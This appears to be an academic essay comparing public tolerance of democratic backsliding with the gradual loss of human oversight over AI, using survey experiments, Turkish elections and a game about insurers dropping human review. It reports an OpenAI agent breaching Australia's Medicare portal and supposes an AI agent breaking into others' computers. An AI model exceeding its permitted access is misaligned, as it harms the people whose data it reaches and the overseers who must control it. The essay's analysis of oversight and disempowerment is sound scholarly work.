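Votes are a crude measure of what people think of their party, because abandoning it usually means supporting an opponent. Three American survey experiments, with 8,800 participants in total, therefore measured feelings and votes separately. In the first, people imagined that a party had won an election in their state either fairly or by cheating, through misinformation or postal-ballot fraud. When their own party had cheated, they rated their support for it 28 points lower on a 100-point scale than when it had won fairly, and their support for the other party 8 points higher. Yet the share who would vote for the other party's candidate at the next election was only 6.4 percentage points higher.

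Gerrymandering, which is often legal, produced the same pattern on a smaller scale in the second experiment. Partisans' support for their own party fell by 4.4 points, and about 2 percent more people were willing to switch. These were immediate reactions to invented events, and the anger might not have lasted until a real election. Still, they suggest that partisans do mind cheating by their own side.

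When the experiments also offered an independent candidate, most of the people who abandoned their party's candidate chose the independent over the other party's candidate. This fits Svolik's view that voters weigh democracy against what they would lose by switching, and it suggests that a lack of acceptable alternatives explains their tolerance better than a lack of conscience does. Even with an independent available, many people who were disappointed in their party still voted for it.

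### China as the side to fear

Many people would first name AI itself, or the companies that make it, as the enemy. *The Artificial Politics of Artificial Intelligence* (Toscano and Stone, 2026) reports a survey of almost 6,200 Americans in which 71 percent of voters saw AI as "concerning" or "a big threat". But an opposing side makes people tolerate norm-breaking only if the norm-breaker seems to protect them from that side. Fear of AI is instead a reason to refuse it.

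A rival state fits the role of opposing side better. RAND's *Majority of Americans See U.S. Leadership in AI as Crucial, Survey Finds* (2025) reports that 72 percent of 2,000 Americans surveyed rated their concern about China becoming the world leader in AI at six or more out of ten, and 38 percent rated it ten. Pew Research Center's *What Americans think about the global AI race* (2026) found that 36 percent believe China is already ahead, three times the share who believe the United States is. Vigers and Lall report in *American Views on AI, National Security in 5 Charts* that 87 percent think it at least somewhat likely that foreign governments will use AI to attack the United States within twenty years.

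Politicians and companies use this fear to argue against rules. *Mutually Assured Deregulation* (2025) calls the result a "Regulation Sacrifice" and quotes Senator Ted Cruz, who said the way to beat China was to out-innovate it, "not saddle AI developers with European-style regulations". Some people who make this argument are sincere, and others want government contracts, looser rules or returns on their investments, as Transformer's *How Silicon Valley sold Washington an AI race* points out.

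The argument has the same structure as the fear that Braley and colleagues studied. If "breaking the rules" means dropping safeguards on AI, an American who thinks China will probably drop its safeguards has a reason to give up American ones, even if that person would prefer both countries to keep them. Mistrust makes p high on both sides. Li (2025), in *Public Trust in Global AI Governance Across Geopolitical Rivals*, surveyed Americans and Chinese about whom they trusted to govern AI. Both publics trusted their own government most and the rival's least.

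Surveys about weapons provide the clearest evidence that this fear changes what people accept. Vigers and Lall report that 39 percent of Americans support developing autonomous weapons that use AI, and that 53 percent would support it if other countries developed them first. These answers come from two questions, with no random assignment, but *AI on the Battlefield?* reports a similar result from an experiment with 2,500 Americans. Support for lethal autonomous weapons rose when people learned that other countries were already developing them. It rose whether those countries were rivals or allies, which is odd if fear of enemies explains the increase. Some respondents may have taken the news as a sign that such weapons are normal, or worried about falling behind any country, including an ally. The kind of enemy also didn't matter in *Does the public support the usage of autonomous weapons?*,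 in which Rosendorf, Smetana and colleagues told people in the United States, Brazil, Germany and China that the opponent was either a terrorist group or an aggressive state.

In *US-China Tech Decoupling Increases Willingness to Share Personal Data in China*, Lee, Larsen and Wu (2025) reminded a random selection of Chinese internet users of either the competition with the United States over AI or American sanctions on Chinese technology companies. This made them more willing to share their personal data with private companies, and more likely to see data as important for Chinese companies' success in AI. The effect was strongest among men and people with a college education, and Lee and colleagues think nationalism explains it. Sharing data is a small loss of control, and people were more willing to accept it because of a foreign rival, much as the comparison with partisan voters would predict.

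Support for safeguards has held up better, even if it means slower development, as Vigers and Lall found. Swartz (2026), in *Voters Prioritize AI Safety (Even If It Means Falling Behind China)*, posed the dilemma more bluntly in an April 2026 poll, asking 2,702 registered voters to choose between stricter rules that might cede the lead to China and keeping the lead with fewer rules. A majority chose stricter rules, and more Republicans wanted regulation than opposed it. Because every respondent had to consider China, the poll can't show how much mentioning China reduced support for rules, but any reduction was too small to create a majority against them.

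Fear of a rival may change who people want in charge of AI without making them want less control over it. Sargent, Scott and Caridi-Doyle (2026), in *Ensuring the Consent of the Governed*, asked the same 2,000 Americans whom they would trust to manage and operate increasingly capable AI systems. People who were more worried about Chinese leadership were more likely to name the American government or private firms, but no more likely to say that no oversight was necessary. Among all respondents, the most popular arrangements were partnerships between countries or between government and business. Vigers and Lall likewise found that 42 percent want the United States to develop AI with a broad group of allies, while 14 percent want it to work alone.

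*AI on the Battlefield?* contains a similar result. News about other countries' weapons increased people's support for building their own, but did not change their support for international cooperation to limit AI in war. These views are consistent in an assurance game, where people can want to arm themselves while p is high and also want an agreement that would lower p.

An experiment on China and civil liberties seems relevant but doesn't settle the matter. *Liberties and Partisanship under Straining US-China Relations* (bin Oslan, 2025) reports that 3,281 Americans read a warning about Chinese spying and cyberattacks, then answered questions about measures such as inspecting social media or letting the president ignore the Supreme Court on security matters. The results were mixed. Every participant read about the threat, and only the political leaning of the think tank that issued the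 warning varied. The experiment therefore tests whether a warning works better when it comes from one's own party, but doesn't measure how much freedom people would give up out of fear of China.

A better test would copy Braley and colleagues by asking Americans how much Chinese people care about AI safeguards, correcting their answers, and seeing whether the Americans became more attached to their own safeguards. Some answers may need correcting. *Governing Artificial Intelligence* (2026) surveyed people in seven countries and found that support for regulating AI was highest in China, the United Kingdom and the United States. But the correction would probably have less effect than correcting what Democrats and Republicans believed about each other. What ordinary Democrats think affects whom their party nominates, while the Chinese public has far less influence over its government, so an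 American could accept the survey result and still expect Beijing to race ahead.

A rival state such as China is thus a counterpart to the opposing party mostly where AI affects national power. The rivalry explains much less about why a parent lets an AI system choose a school, or why a hospital lets one write its letters, because handing over these tasks would look attractive even without it.

### Turning away without electing an opponent

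A person who dislikes what an AI service is doing can stop using it or switch to another. This takes time and effort, but it doesn't put anyone they fear into office. American users even switch to the supposed enemy. RAND notes that in January 2025, the Chinese company DeepSeek's chatbot became the most downloaded app in both Apple's and Google's app stores. The people who downloaded it may not be the ones who worry about China. Still, nobody found the downloads strange, whereas it would be very strange for a partisan to vote for the other party to get a slightly better deal on parking permits.

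But leaving protects only the person who leaves. Protecting control across society takes laws, and people have to vote to get them. Here, too, they currently seem to give up less than a voter who abandons a party that breaks democratic rules. *Governing Artificial Intelligence* found that political ideology made no difference to support for AI regulation. Where that is true, conservatives who want safeguards can look for a conservative candidate who will provide them.

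Toscano and Stone told respondents that the Democratic or Republican candidate in their district had taken a certain position on AI, and asked whether this made them more or less likely to vote for that candidate. They varied the party and position at random. Voters on both sides rewarded candidates who would make AI companies liable for harm to children, and Trump voters strongly favored Republicans who took this position. Republican voters can therefore reward a candidate for this position without crossing party lines, as they could if the independent candidate were on the ballot from the start.

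The survey was an easier test than a real election, because respondents could say "more likely" without choosing between two candidates or giving anything up. Protecting children is also an unusually easy cause to support. Republicans nationally were close to neutral on a less emotional proposal, to stop states from passing their own AI laws. The Institute for Family Studies, which published the survey, had campaigned against that proposal, though Toscano and Stone tried to word their questions neutrally. If the parties came to take opposite sides on AI, some voters could no longer get safeguards without electing people whose other policies they found unacceptable, as in the experiments on democracy.

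Opting out also becomes harder for a whole country. Citizens who want slower AI development can't choose their country's rival, and if their own country slows down, China may take the lead. Anyone who believes this faces a choice much like the partisan's, in which punishing one's own side helps the other. Swartz's poll made voters choose with this risk in view, and most said they would accept it, though they have not yet had to.

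### The same violation in a town without parties

To see what an opposing side contributes, imagine a town of 1,000 voters whose mayor starts prosecuting journalists. Suppose first that it has two parties of 500 voters each. The party out of power publicizes the prosecutions in every leaflet, so everybody hears about them. Most of the mayor's supporters stay loyal because they fear the other party or can't bear its policies, but 100 switch, and the mayor loses 600 to 400.

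In a version of the town without parties, the mayor does the same thing, but there is no rival group that would do worse, and a challenger agrees with the mayor on everything except the prosecutions. Voters give up nothing by removing the mayor, so everyone who knows about the prosecutions votes for the challenger. But there is no party to print leaflets. If only 300 people hear what happened and the rest vote for the familiar name, the mayor wins by 700 to 300. The town is less tolerant of the violation than it was with parties, but worse at correcting it.

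These numbers depend on how many people find out. Once more than 500 do, the town without parties removes the mayor too, and at 900 it does so far more decisively than the divided town. The example also assumes that everyone who knows will act, which is too generous. In Graham and Svolik's experiment, few respondents deserted a violator even when the candidates' policies were equally attractive. The candidates could still differ in party and other traits, so the experiment doesn't cleanly test politics without sides. But it suggests that some people overlook a violation even when they would give up little by switching candidates, and they might also overlook a loss of control over AI.

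The party has every reason to expose the mayor's violations, but the mayor's supporters may not believe its leaflets because they come from an opponent. The third experiment on cheating parties presented the same report of gerrymandering as coming from either Fox News, which Republicans tend to trust, or MSNBC, which Democrats tend to trust. When the report came from their own side's channel, 3 percent more people were willing to vote for the other party. When it came from the other side's channel, there was no increase. Most of the differences between the two channels were too small to be statistically reliable, but they were in the direction one would expect.

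AI is closer to the town without parties, but it still has critics who gain from exposing harm, including reporters, campaigners and politicians looking for a popular cause. Where the parties are not divided over AI, people have less reason to dismiss these critics as partisans. But the critics don't check as routinely as a party out of power, which employs people to go through everything the government does because any violation they find might win the next election. A foreign rival has the motive and the staff to do something similar for AI, but Americans and Chinese trust each other's governments least of all, so a warning from Beijing that Americans were losing control of their AI would probably convince very few Americans.

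## Erosion by an incumbent and erosion by many hands

An opposition party knows whose conduct to examine because specific people proposed and signed each law. But people could lose control over AI through decisions so small and numerous that nobody is responsible for the result.

### One check at a time

In executive aggrandizement, an incumbent government erodes democracy piece by piece, but that one government can be held accountable for the total. Turkey under Recep Tayyip Erdoğan is one of Bermeo's main examples. His Justice and Development Party (AKP) won the 2002 national election and passed more than five hundred laws in its first two years. In 2010 Erdoğan won a referendum on about two dozen constitutional changes, which let the president name fourteen of the seventeen judges on the Constitutional Court. A 2014 law gave the justice minister control over the body that disciplines judges,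 and more than three thousand judges lost their posts within six months.

Bermeo observes that slow erosion often lacks "the bright spark that ignites an effective call to action". Few people will march against a change in voter registration, and when judges or journalists protest, the government can dismiss them as special interests. *The Anatomy of Democratic Backsliding* (Haggard 2021) argues that small abuses also divide and disorient the opposition. Some members want to fight a new media law, for example, while others would rather save their strength for the next election.

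Both cases therefore involve gradual loss. But a Turkish voter who considered all these changes together would have seen that the same party was responsible for them, and could have voted against it.

### What it takes to stop a ruler

It is not enough for one citizen to add up the changes if others don't. Weingast (1997), in *The Political Foundations of Democracy and the Rule of the Law*, treats the defense of rights as a coordination problem among citizens. In the simplest version, a ruler faces two groups. A group loses something by resisting, and resistance works only if both groups take part, so the ruler can rob one group and pay the other not to resist.

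Suppose, with invented numbers, that the ruler takes 3 from group A and gives 1 to group B, and that a group loses 1 by resisting. B gains 1 if it goes along and loses 1 if it helps A bring down the ruler. If this happens only once, B will go along. But if the ruler keeps doing it and is equally likely to pick either group as the victim, each group loses an average of 1 per round, because it loses 3 half the time and gains 1 the other half. Helping A today leaves B worse off by 2 than going along, but B recovers that after two rounds if A returns the favor and rulers learn to leave both groups alone. Weingast calls such limits on rulers self-enforcing, because officials respect them out of self-interest.

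The bargain fails if the groups can't agree on what they are defending. If A regards a media law as an attack on the press and B regards it as routine, A will resist alone, lose 1 and achieve nothing. In *Microfoundations of the Rule of Law*, Hadfield and Weingast (2014) argue more generally that when punishment depends on many separate people, they need a shared scheme for deciding what deserves it. A constitution can supply one. England's Glorious Revolution of 1688, one of Weingast's cases, led to a written declaration of rights. People who disagreed about most things could then recognise the same violation when a monarch committed it.

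### Istanbul votes twice

Istanbul's 2019 mayoral election came close to testing this argument. On March 31, the AKP's candidate, Binali Yıldırım, lost to Ekrem İmamoğlu of the Republican People's Party (CHP) by 13,729 votes out of almost 8.9 million. The AKP demanded a new election. Its best evidence was that the committee chairs at 754 of the city's 31,186 ballot boxes were not civil servants, which broke a minor and often ignored rule. On May 6, the national electoral commission annulled the result by seven votes to four, with its chief justice dissenting. It let the district and council results stand, where the AKP had done better, although the same committees had counted those votes too.

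The rerun took place on June 23 with the same main candidates, and İmamoğlu won by 806,014 votes. In *Voting Against Autocracy*, Svolik (2023) combined the results from individual ballot boxes with surveys to estimate who had changed their behavior between the two elections. About 88 percent of the 10.6 million eligible voters did the same thing both times. The rest changed in every direction, but mostly against the AKP.

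| Change between March and June | Against the AKP | In its favor | Net effect on the CHP's lead |
|---|---|---|---|
| Switched between the AKP and the CHP | 298,000 | 88,000 | 420,000 |
| Moved between abstaining and voting CHP | 399,000 | 38,000 | 361,000 |
| Moved between voting AKP and abstaining | 220,000 | 210,000 | 10,000 |

Each switch from the AKP to the CHP adds two votes to the lead, because it takes one from the AKP and gives one to the CHP. Added to the 13,729-vote lead from March, these movements give a lead of about 805,000, almost exactly the actual margin.

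Anger at the annulment explains the swing much better than the economy, which Svolik also considered. An economic explanation would have required the equivalent of a 4.6 percent rise in unemployment within three months, more than Turkey had seen in the AKP's seventeen years in power.

However, the AKP had been weakening Turkish institutions for years, and its supporters still voted for it in March. They knew who was responsible then as well as they did in June. That knowledge made it possible to punish the party, but was not enough to bring the punishment about. By June, the party had also committed an act few people could mistake for routine administration, and voters could respond within twelve weeks. Even among people who had voted for the AKP in March, 27 percent disapproved of the annulment.

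The most committed democrats didn't decide the result either, because they had left the AKP long before, if they had ever supported it. Svolik describes the voters who did decide it as pragmatic and persuadable. The case probably shows about the most that voters will do, since incumbents usually act less blatantly and voters usually wait years for a chance to respond. Winning also didn't protect İmamoğlu for good. The Turkish authorities jailed him in March 2025, by which time he was Erdoğan's leading rival.

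### The railway nobody voted to close

In the 1950s, a passenger railway was the only reliable way to reach Ithaca, New York, in all weather. It was also slow and uncomfortable, so people went by car, bus or plane when they could. Futility Closet's *A Closed Road* (2016) tells how the railway, short of revenue, closed the line in May 1959, to the dismay of the commuters who had been avoiding it. A traveler who took the bus in good weather was deciding only about that trip, and had no way to say they wanted the train to keep running for the winter.

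The economist Alfred Kahn called this the "tyranny of small decisions" in a 1966 article. He argued that customers whose purchases add up to an outcome might not have "voted for that outcome if that large decision had ever been presented". He later proposed testing this by asking all the residents how much they would have pledged each year, in prepaid tickets, to keep the trains running. If the pledges exceeded what the residents had actually spent on tickets, the market had failed to reflect what they wanted. Kahn thought the pledges would have been higher, though his only evidence was his sense of what he himself would have pledged.

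The loss of the railway is an example of diffuse erosion, in which many separate decisions together cause a loss that none of them aims at or would cause alone. The ecologist William Odum found the same pattern in the coastal marshes of Connecticut and Massachusetts. Hundreds of small conversions destroyed almost half of the marshes between 1950 and 1970, though the public might well have voted to save them.

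Diffuse erosion also makes it hard to hold any one person responsible, because many people contribute to the outcome. The political theorist Dennis Thompson called this the problem of many hands. In a hypothetical hospital, nobody can any longer explain or overrule the AI system that sets treatment priorities. A manager bought the system to shorten waiting times, the doctors gradually stopped checking its rankings, and the insurer began to pay only for treatments it ranked highly. Each of them could truthfully say that the hospital would probably have ended up in the same position without them.

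Such a loss also lacks the shared line that Weingast's citizens need. A patient who objects to the tenth handover has to explain why the first nine were acceptable, and other patients may draw the line at the third or the twentieth.

### Ten insurers and their reviewers

Ithaca's travelers were free to keep taking the train, but companies may have less choice about AI. Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues (2025), in *Gradual Disempowerment*, expect AI systems eventually to make better and faster decisions about investment, suppliers and the use of resources. A company whose employees must check each decision can then move only as fast as they can read. It will lose business to companies that don't check, perhaps until it can no longer compete. Expecting automation speeds up the shift to AI, because neither companies nor students want to invest in a skill that a machine is about to replace. Eventually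 fewer people can take the work back. Kulveit and colleagues see states under similar pressure from their rivals.

A small game with invented numbers shows how this could hurt even the companies. Ten insurers each earn 10 a year while their employees review every claim that an AI system refuses. An insurer that drops the review saves 3. But each insurer that drops it costs every one of the ten 0.5, because uncaught mistakes make the public distrust insurance in general and fewer people learn the reviewers' job. If k insurers have dropped the review, each insurer's yearly earnings are

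with review = 10 − 0.5k

without review = 13 − 0.5k

| Insurers that have dropped the review | Earnings with review | Earnings without review |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10 | – |
| 1 | 9.5 | 12.5 |
| 5 | 7.5 | 10.5 |
| 7 | 6.5 | 9.5 |
| 10 | – | 8 |

An insurer gains 2.5 by dropping the review, whatever the others do, because it saves 3 and bears only 0.5 of the 5 in damage that its decision does to the industry. All ten therefore drop the review and earn 8 each, when they could each have earned 10 if all had kept it.

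A director who keeps the review on principle can't do so for long. Suppose investors close any insurer that earns less than 7. Once seven insurers have dropped the review, those that still have it earn 6.5 and go out of business. Their customers move to insurers without reviewers, so the director's decision changes only which insurers survive.

The insurers are in a prisoner's dilemma, while an assurance game fits voters who fear the other party. Reassuring the insurers about each other would therefore not help. Even if an insurer learned that all nine competitors sincerely wanted to keep human review, it would still earn 12.5 by dropping it and 10 by keeping it.

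If a regulator fined insurers 3 a year for not having human review, an insurer would lose 0.5 by dropping it, so all ten would keep their reviewers and earn 10. Every insurer would vote for this fine, even those that would drop human review without it.

But the fine works only while the saving is small. If better AI raises the saving from 3 to 6, an insurer gains 2.5 by dropping the review, even after paying the fine. Without a fine, all ten would now earn 11 with no reviewers, more than the 10 they earn with them. The insurers would then switch from supporting the rule to lobbying against it, though customers with wrongly refused claims would need it as much as ever. Kulveit and colleagues make this argument about limits on AI in general. The more value a limit sacrifices, the stronger the incentive to get around it, and a country that keeps its limits may fall behind countries that don't.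 So they regard most such limits as stopgaps, though perhaps important ones.

The game's bleak result depends on how it distributes the damage. If courts made each insurer pay more than 2.5 a year for its own wrongful refusals, insurers would keep their reviewers without any agreement. Human review may also pay for itself while AI systems still make expensive mistakes, in which case competing insurers would save nothing by dropping it. How diffuse the erosion is depends partly on the law, because assigning the damage to whoever caused it makes someone responsible for each decision again.

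### A few companies with names

The game leaves out the company that sells all ten insurers their AI system. Thousands of organisations may be handing over decisions, but only a few companies, chiefly Anthropic, OpenAI and Google, make the most capable models available to them. Governments buy from these companies too and can set conditions on what they buy. A rule that made suppliers build human sign-off into any system that refuses claims would reach every insurer through a few firms. In this respect AI is closer to an incumbent than to Ithaca's travelers.

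In 2026, governments had no trouble finding someone to question about an AI incident. In June, an OpenAI agent (an AI system that carries out tasks with little supervision) breached a data portal of Medicare, Australia's public health insurance. Nobody suggested that responsibility for the breach was too widely spread to assign. *Australia plots AI crackdown after OpenAI's Medicare breach* (Information Age, 2026) reports that the prime minister described the direct effects as minor but the incident as "completely unacceptable", and that the government had heard about it only in September.

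The US Federal Trade Commission, which protects consumers, subpoenaed OpenAI and Anthropic, reportedly for documents on safety incidents, safeguards and privacy (CBS News, *FTC issues subpoenas to Anthropic and OpenAI over safety incidents*, 2026). It then demanded testimony from Anthropic's executives. Anthropic said the investigation could bring significant costs and change how it designs its models (Axios, *The FTC is demanding Anthropic execs testify in expanding AI safety probe*, 2026). A company that may have to redesign its product has a reason to be careful, even though a subpoena is not a finding of wrongdoing.

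These cases weaken the claim that there is nobody to hold responsible. But they are the easiest kind of case, because a breach happens on a particular date and investigators can ask who let it happen. The commission is using its power over unfair or deceptive business practices, and an insurer that openly replaces its reviewers with a system that works well may be doing nothing unfair or deceptive. The gradual loss that Kulveit and colleagues describe could happen through thousands of such lawful purchases, so regulators could punish every breach without slowing it.

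In Ithaca, too, an identifiable company, the railway, made the final decision to close the line. Angry residents knew where to send their letters, but the letters would not have filled the trains. A subsidy might have saved the line by changing what the railway could afford to do. To work, a rule for AI suppliers would similarly have to change what their customers gain by removing people.

### Asking for a common rule

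In the game, every insurer wants a rule that binds all ten. Something similar happened among AI companies on July 28, 2026, when more than 1,100 of their employees published an open letter, *Pacing the Frontier*. They asked the American government to back an international effort on tools to "deliberately pace" automated AI development, in which AI systems do much of the work of building their successors. Any one of them could have resigned instead, but their company could then have hired someone less worried to replace them.

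Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, called for a slowdown in September, and Elon Musk and the heads of OpenAI and Google DeepMind supported the call. In November, in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026), Amodei proposed legislation that would require risk assessments and outside testing, place evaluators inside the companies, and let the government block risky training. He opposes a general pause, but his proposal would make a company wait, perhaps 60 to 90 days, before using a much stronger model to help build the next one. This waiting period resembles the fine in the game, because a company that waited alone would fall up to three months behind its competitors, but if all of them waited, none would lose its place.

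*AI leaders beg* (Axios, 2026) reports that David Sacks, an adviser to President Trump, called the November plan "regulatory capture". The suspicion is reasonable in principle. Large companies could ask for rules to protect their position, because they can afford evaluators and paperwork that might ruin a small competitor. A sincere request may look the same as a self-serving one, since companies caught in a prisoner's dilemma and companies trying to form a cartel both want a rule for the whole industry. One way to tell them apart is to see whom the rule would burden most. A delay between much stronger models would fall on the companies that build them, which counts somewhat against the charge, but general testing requirements could burden newcomers more.

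Taken at face value, the requests show that some of the people making the decisions see a collective problem and want help with it. An incumbent who is weakening the courts doesn't normally ask for stronger courts. But people who make such a request give up nothing until a legislature acts on it, just as the insurers would vote for the fine and drop their reviewers in the meantime. The proposals also deal with how fast companies develop AI, and would leave a hospital or an insurer free to hand over as much as it liked to the models already on sale. They could, however, allow time to write rules on those handovers.

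### Whether people would put up with it

Jedlička (2026), in *Why do we need social singularity?*, objects that theories of gradual disempowerment treat everyone except companies and officials as onlookers. Kulveit and colleagues describe a process in which each loss of influence makes the next more likely. Jedlička finds hardly any feedback in their account that works in the other direction, such as a strike that makes companies slow down. Earlier technological upheavals produced plenty of such feedback. English textile workers known as the Luddites broke machines in 1811 and 1812, and farm laborers destroyed threshing machines in the Swing Riots of the 1830s.

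Jedlička sees early signs of the same thing with AI. Some opponents have gone on hunger strike, and others have tried to sabotage AI models by corrupting their training data. Hollywood's writers went on strike in 2023 and demanded rules on the use of AI. Many of the people whose jobs are now at risk are skilled professionals, who may be better able to organise than the weavers were. How people interpret a layoff may matter more than its true cause, because people who blame AI will be angry at it even if the company's own bad decisions led to the job cuts.

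People may even react before anything has happened. Jedlička calls it a "social singularity" when the expectation of very powerful AI changes society so abruptly that it redirects the technology. People frightened by a prediction of disempowerment could then prevent it. Countries would probably also take different paths, since the European Union regulates AI more strictly than the United States does and the Chinese Communist Party can control both its use and the public discussion of it.

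Kulveit and colleagues could reply by drawing on their own discussion of protest. They point out that rulers have always depended on soldiers and police who might refuse an order, and on a population that might revolt. AI could take over much police and army work, and could help a government predict unrest and stop it before it spreads. Strikes also lose their force when employers no longer need the strikers. Jedlička's own examples partly support them. The Luddites and the Swing rioters often had only a short-lived effect, as Jedlička acknowledges, and mechanisation continued. Jedlička also accepts that some paths may end in disempowerment anyway, and that a failed revolt can strengthen the order it attacked.

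Much therefore depends on timing. A government can't use robot police to put down a strike in 2027 if the robots won't work until 2040. Jedlička's objection is strong while employers still need most of their workers and states still need human police. Kulveit and colleagues' argument doesn't rule out an effective revolt in that period, and they say intervention is still possible. But their reply becomes stronger the longer people wait, and a gradual loss of control gives people many reasons to wait.

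Conflict could also create the opposing sides that AI mostly lacks now. Jedlička imagines a bloc of "AI-loyalists", whose income depends on AI, facing "anti-AI radicals" who have lost work or independence to it. The radicals would look for abuses as diligently as a party out of power, which would make correction possible. But the conflict could also make the comparison with voters more accurate, because people who disliked the radicals might start to excuse AI failures they would otherwise have condemned, as partisans do with their own politicians.

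### Nobody to excuse and no day to vote

Erosion through AI is more diffuse than erosion by an incumbent, but the difference is smaller than it first appears, because a few companies decide what AI can do and how soon. AI differs most from an incumbent in that many others decide what to hand over to it.

It is harder to tell whether voters tolerate violations because a particular person committed them. Partisans are more lenient toward violations by their own side, but the combined effect of ten thousand purchasing decisions belongs to no side, so no one can excuse it out of loyalty. Candidate-choice experiments attribute every violation to a candidate, so they can't show how people would judge one that nobody in particular committed. People might judge it more harshly, or they might accept it as something no one could have prevented.

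When no single actor is responsible for the loss of control, people have another reason to tolerate it. A Turkish voter could hope to help remove the AKP by switching, but the insurer in the game has good reason to think that keeping its reviewers won't prevent the loss, and so may a hospital or a school. People who would never excuse a politician for doing this could go along with it because refusing seems pointless. Spreading the decisions across many actors removes one motive for tolerance but adds another, and it takes away much of the means of correction. On balance, it makes correction less likely than under an incumbent, unless laws make someone identifiable responsible for each decision.

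The lack of a scheduled vote makes this worse. An election solves part of Weingast's coordination problem by setting a date on which everyone can act at once. A voter in Istanbul could decide that voting was worthwhile without first persuading 400,000 abstainers to turn out. Orbán's opponents waited sixteen years, but they had a fixed day every four years to try again. No scheduled vote forces a decision about AI. People elect the politicians who could regulate it, but they choose them for their views on taxes and immigration as well, so a government can win an election without learning what its voters think about human control.

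Voters could decide narrower questions directly. Some American states let citizens put a proposal on the ballot by petition, and one such proposal could require a human to review every refused insurance claim. That would put Kahn's large decision to the people whose small decisions would otherwise settle it, and if the proposal passed, they would have a rule whose violation they could all recognise. The vote would have to come early, because human review would take longer to restore than political power. Bermeo wrote of democracies that "as long as some electoral competition takes place, power can be clawed back", and a new mayor can take over the old one's offices within days. But an insurer that had lost its last experienced reviewer would need years to train new ones, and might have no one left to teach them.

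## Whether a loss of control would be seen

To protect human review before the last reviewers leave, voters have to notice in time that reviewers are leaving. Candidate-choice experiments don't show how likely voters are to notice, because respondents are told about the violation. They read, for example, that a candidate wants to prosecute journalists, then decide how much they mind. Outside a survey, voters first have to hear about the prosecutions, and if an AI system refuses someone's insurance claim, that person may never learn that no human looked at the claim.

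### Three ways to miss a loss

Sometimes people don't notice a loss because somebody hides it. A government that secretly taps the opposition's phones makes elections less fair, but voters can't react because they don't know about it. Similarly, a company may discover that one of its AI agents broke into somebody else's computers and keep quiet about it for weeks.

Other losses happen in public, but people don't recognise them as losses. When a legislature gives itself the power to review how officials count ballots, many voters see the law as routine administration. A tax office may announce that an AI system now drafts every assessment and that an official signs each one. If the officials only have time to sign, they no longer control the assessments, even though the announcement is accurate.

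People can also recognise a loss and then get used to it. Yeung (2025), in *Dynamic Democratic Backsliding*, found that Americans punish an incumbent sooner when violations start out serious and become milder than when they start small and get worse. Small first steps may change what people regard as normal, but voters may also just be waiting for a serious violation, which comes later when the violations start small. With AI, a bank's customers might be furious the first time they can't reach a human, but five years later no longer think to ask for one.

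The remedies also differ. Disclosure helps when a loss of control is kept secret, but it doesn't help people who have the facts but miss what they mean. Those people need an explanation, and people who have got used to a loss need a record of how things were before.

### How well voters see backsliding

Voters often miss the early steps of backsliding. Clayton (2022), in *The Public's Response to Democratic Backsliding*, told 2,914 Americans about something a party had done in another state's legislature. Some read about a harmless action. Others read that the party had passed a law letting the legislature review the ballot count and accept or reject the result. The rest read about the same law and how the party later used it to throw out the result of the next election, which it had lost and claimed, on very little evidence, was rigged.

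Among respondents who read only about the law, 64.8 percent saw a threat to democracy, compared with 75.1 percent of those who also read about its later misuse. But 43.8 percent saw a threat even in the harmless action, so the law alone raised the share by 21 points and the full story raised it by 31. About two thirds of this increase therefore came from the law itself, before anyone had misused it. Even so, 44.5 percent of those who read only about the law supported it, while about a third of those who read the full story supported what the party did. Respondents felt less threatened when their own party's politicians presented the law as good for democracy, although Bor and Mazepus found that such excuses have little effect.

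The difficulty is partly that voters have to guess what a politician intends. In *A Wolf in Sheep's Clothing* (2025), Chiopris, Nalepa and Vanberg use a mathematical model to show that citizens who firmly oppose authoritarianism can still bring about backsliding, because they can't tell whether a reformer is sincere or is preparing to seize power. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a voter gains 1 from a court reform if the government is sincere and loses 4 if it isn't. The voter should support the government if the chance of bad faith is below one in five. A voter who cares more about democracy, and would lose 9, should still support it if the chance is below one in ten, so both voters will sometimes help an autocrat without wanting to.

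In the Polish experiment described in *Are Citizens Vigilant of Changing the Balance of Power*, party loyalty affected how people judged the motives behind a proposal to change checks and balances. People thought their own party meant well, while supporters of other parties saw malice in the same proposal. Participants were generally quite vigilant, but they were less suspicious of an ordinary administrative reform.

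Guessing at intentions helps much less with AI. A hospital manager who buys an AI system to shorten waiting times is probably sincere, but the doctors may lose their skills anyway. Finding out whether the manager can be trusted won't tell patients what the purchase will lead to in ten years, which the manager doesn't know either.

### Whether voters know what they give up

Political scientists disagree about whether voters knowingly trade democracy away or fail to see the violation. Graham and Svolik take the first view, since most of their respondents recognised the practices in question as undemocratic. *The value of liberal democracy*, by Ferrer, Hernández and colleagues (2025), supports this view with evidence from seven countries. About 12,900 people compared invented countries that differed in their respect for democratic principles and in the income the respondent would have there,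 which let the researchers estimate how much income each principle was worth to respondents. Most respondents would give up free elections only if their income more than doubled. In most of the seven countries, a raise of about 30 percent was enough to make up for losing the freedom to demonstrate.

These respondents could read exactly what each country lacked, so ignorance of the violation can't explain the low prices. Some may still have undervalued what they were giving up, since a person who has never needed to demonstrate may not know what the freedom to do so is worth. Ferrer and colleagues also found that people give up liberal principles more readily one at a time, which is how backsliding usually happens.

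In *Rationalizing Democracy*, Krishnarajan (2022) argues that many voters never face the trade-off, because they persuade themselves that conduct they like is democratic. In the main experiment, conducted in the United States in October and November 2020, 3,331 respondents each read four short reports about an unnamed senator. In one, the senator holds a press conference on Obamacare, the American health-care law. In the undemocratic version, the senator also bars all journalists from newspapers on the other side of politics. Respondents then said how the senator's behavior affected American democracy.

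When a right-wing senator broke a democratic rule, 62 percent of left-wing respondents considered the conduct highly undemocratic, but only 36 percent did when a left-wing senator did the same thing. Among right-wing respondents, 51 percent condemned left-wing violations this strongly and 27 percent condemned right-wing ones. Nearly half of each camp also thought that ordinary conduct by the other side, which broke no democratic rule, made the country "much less democratic".

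Krishnarajan estimates that 66 percent of citizens consider a violation they like politically at least as democratic as lawful conduct they dislike. The estimate uses average answers at each point on a left-right scale, so some people in the 66 percent may not think this way. The written explanations still fit the argument, since people who judged by their politics wrote about taxes, immigration and the good of the country, while the others wrote about protest, speech and voting. A shorter version of the experiment found the same bias in most of 22 democracies, with Israel the clearest exception.

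Some respondents may have used the question about democracy to say that they disliked the senator. Krishnarajan tried to prevent this by first asking whether they approved of the senator's behavior, but one such question may not have been enough in the weeks around a presidential election.

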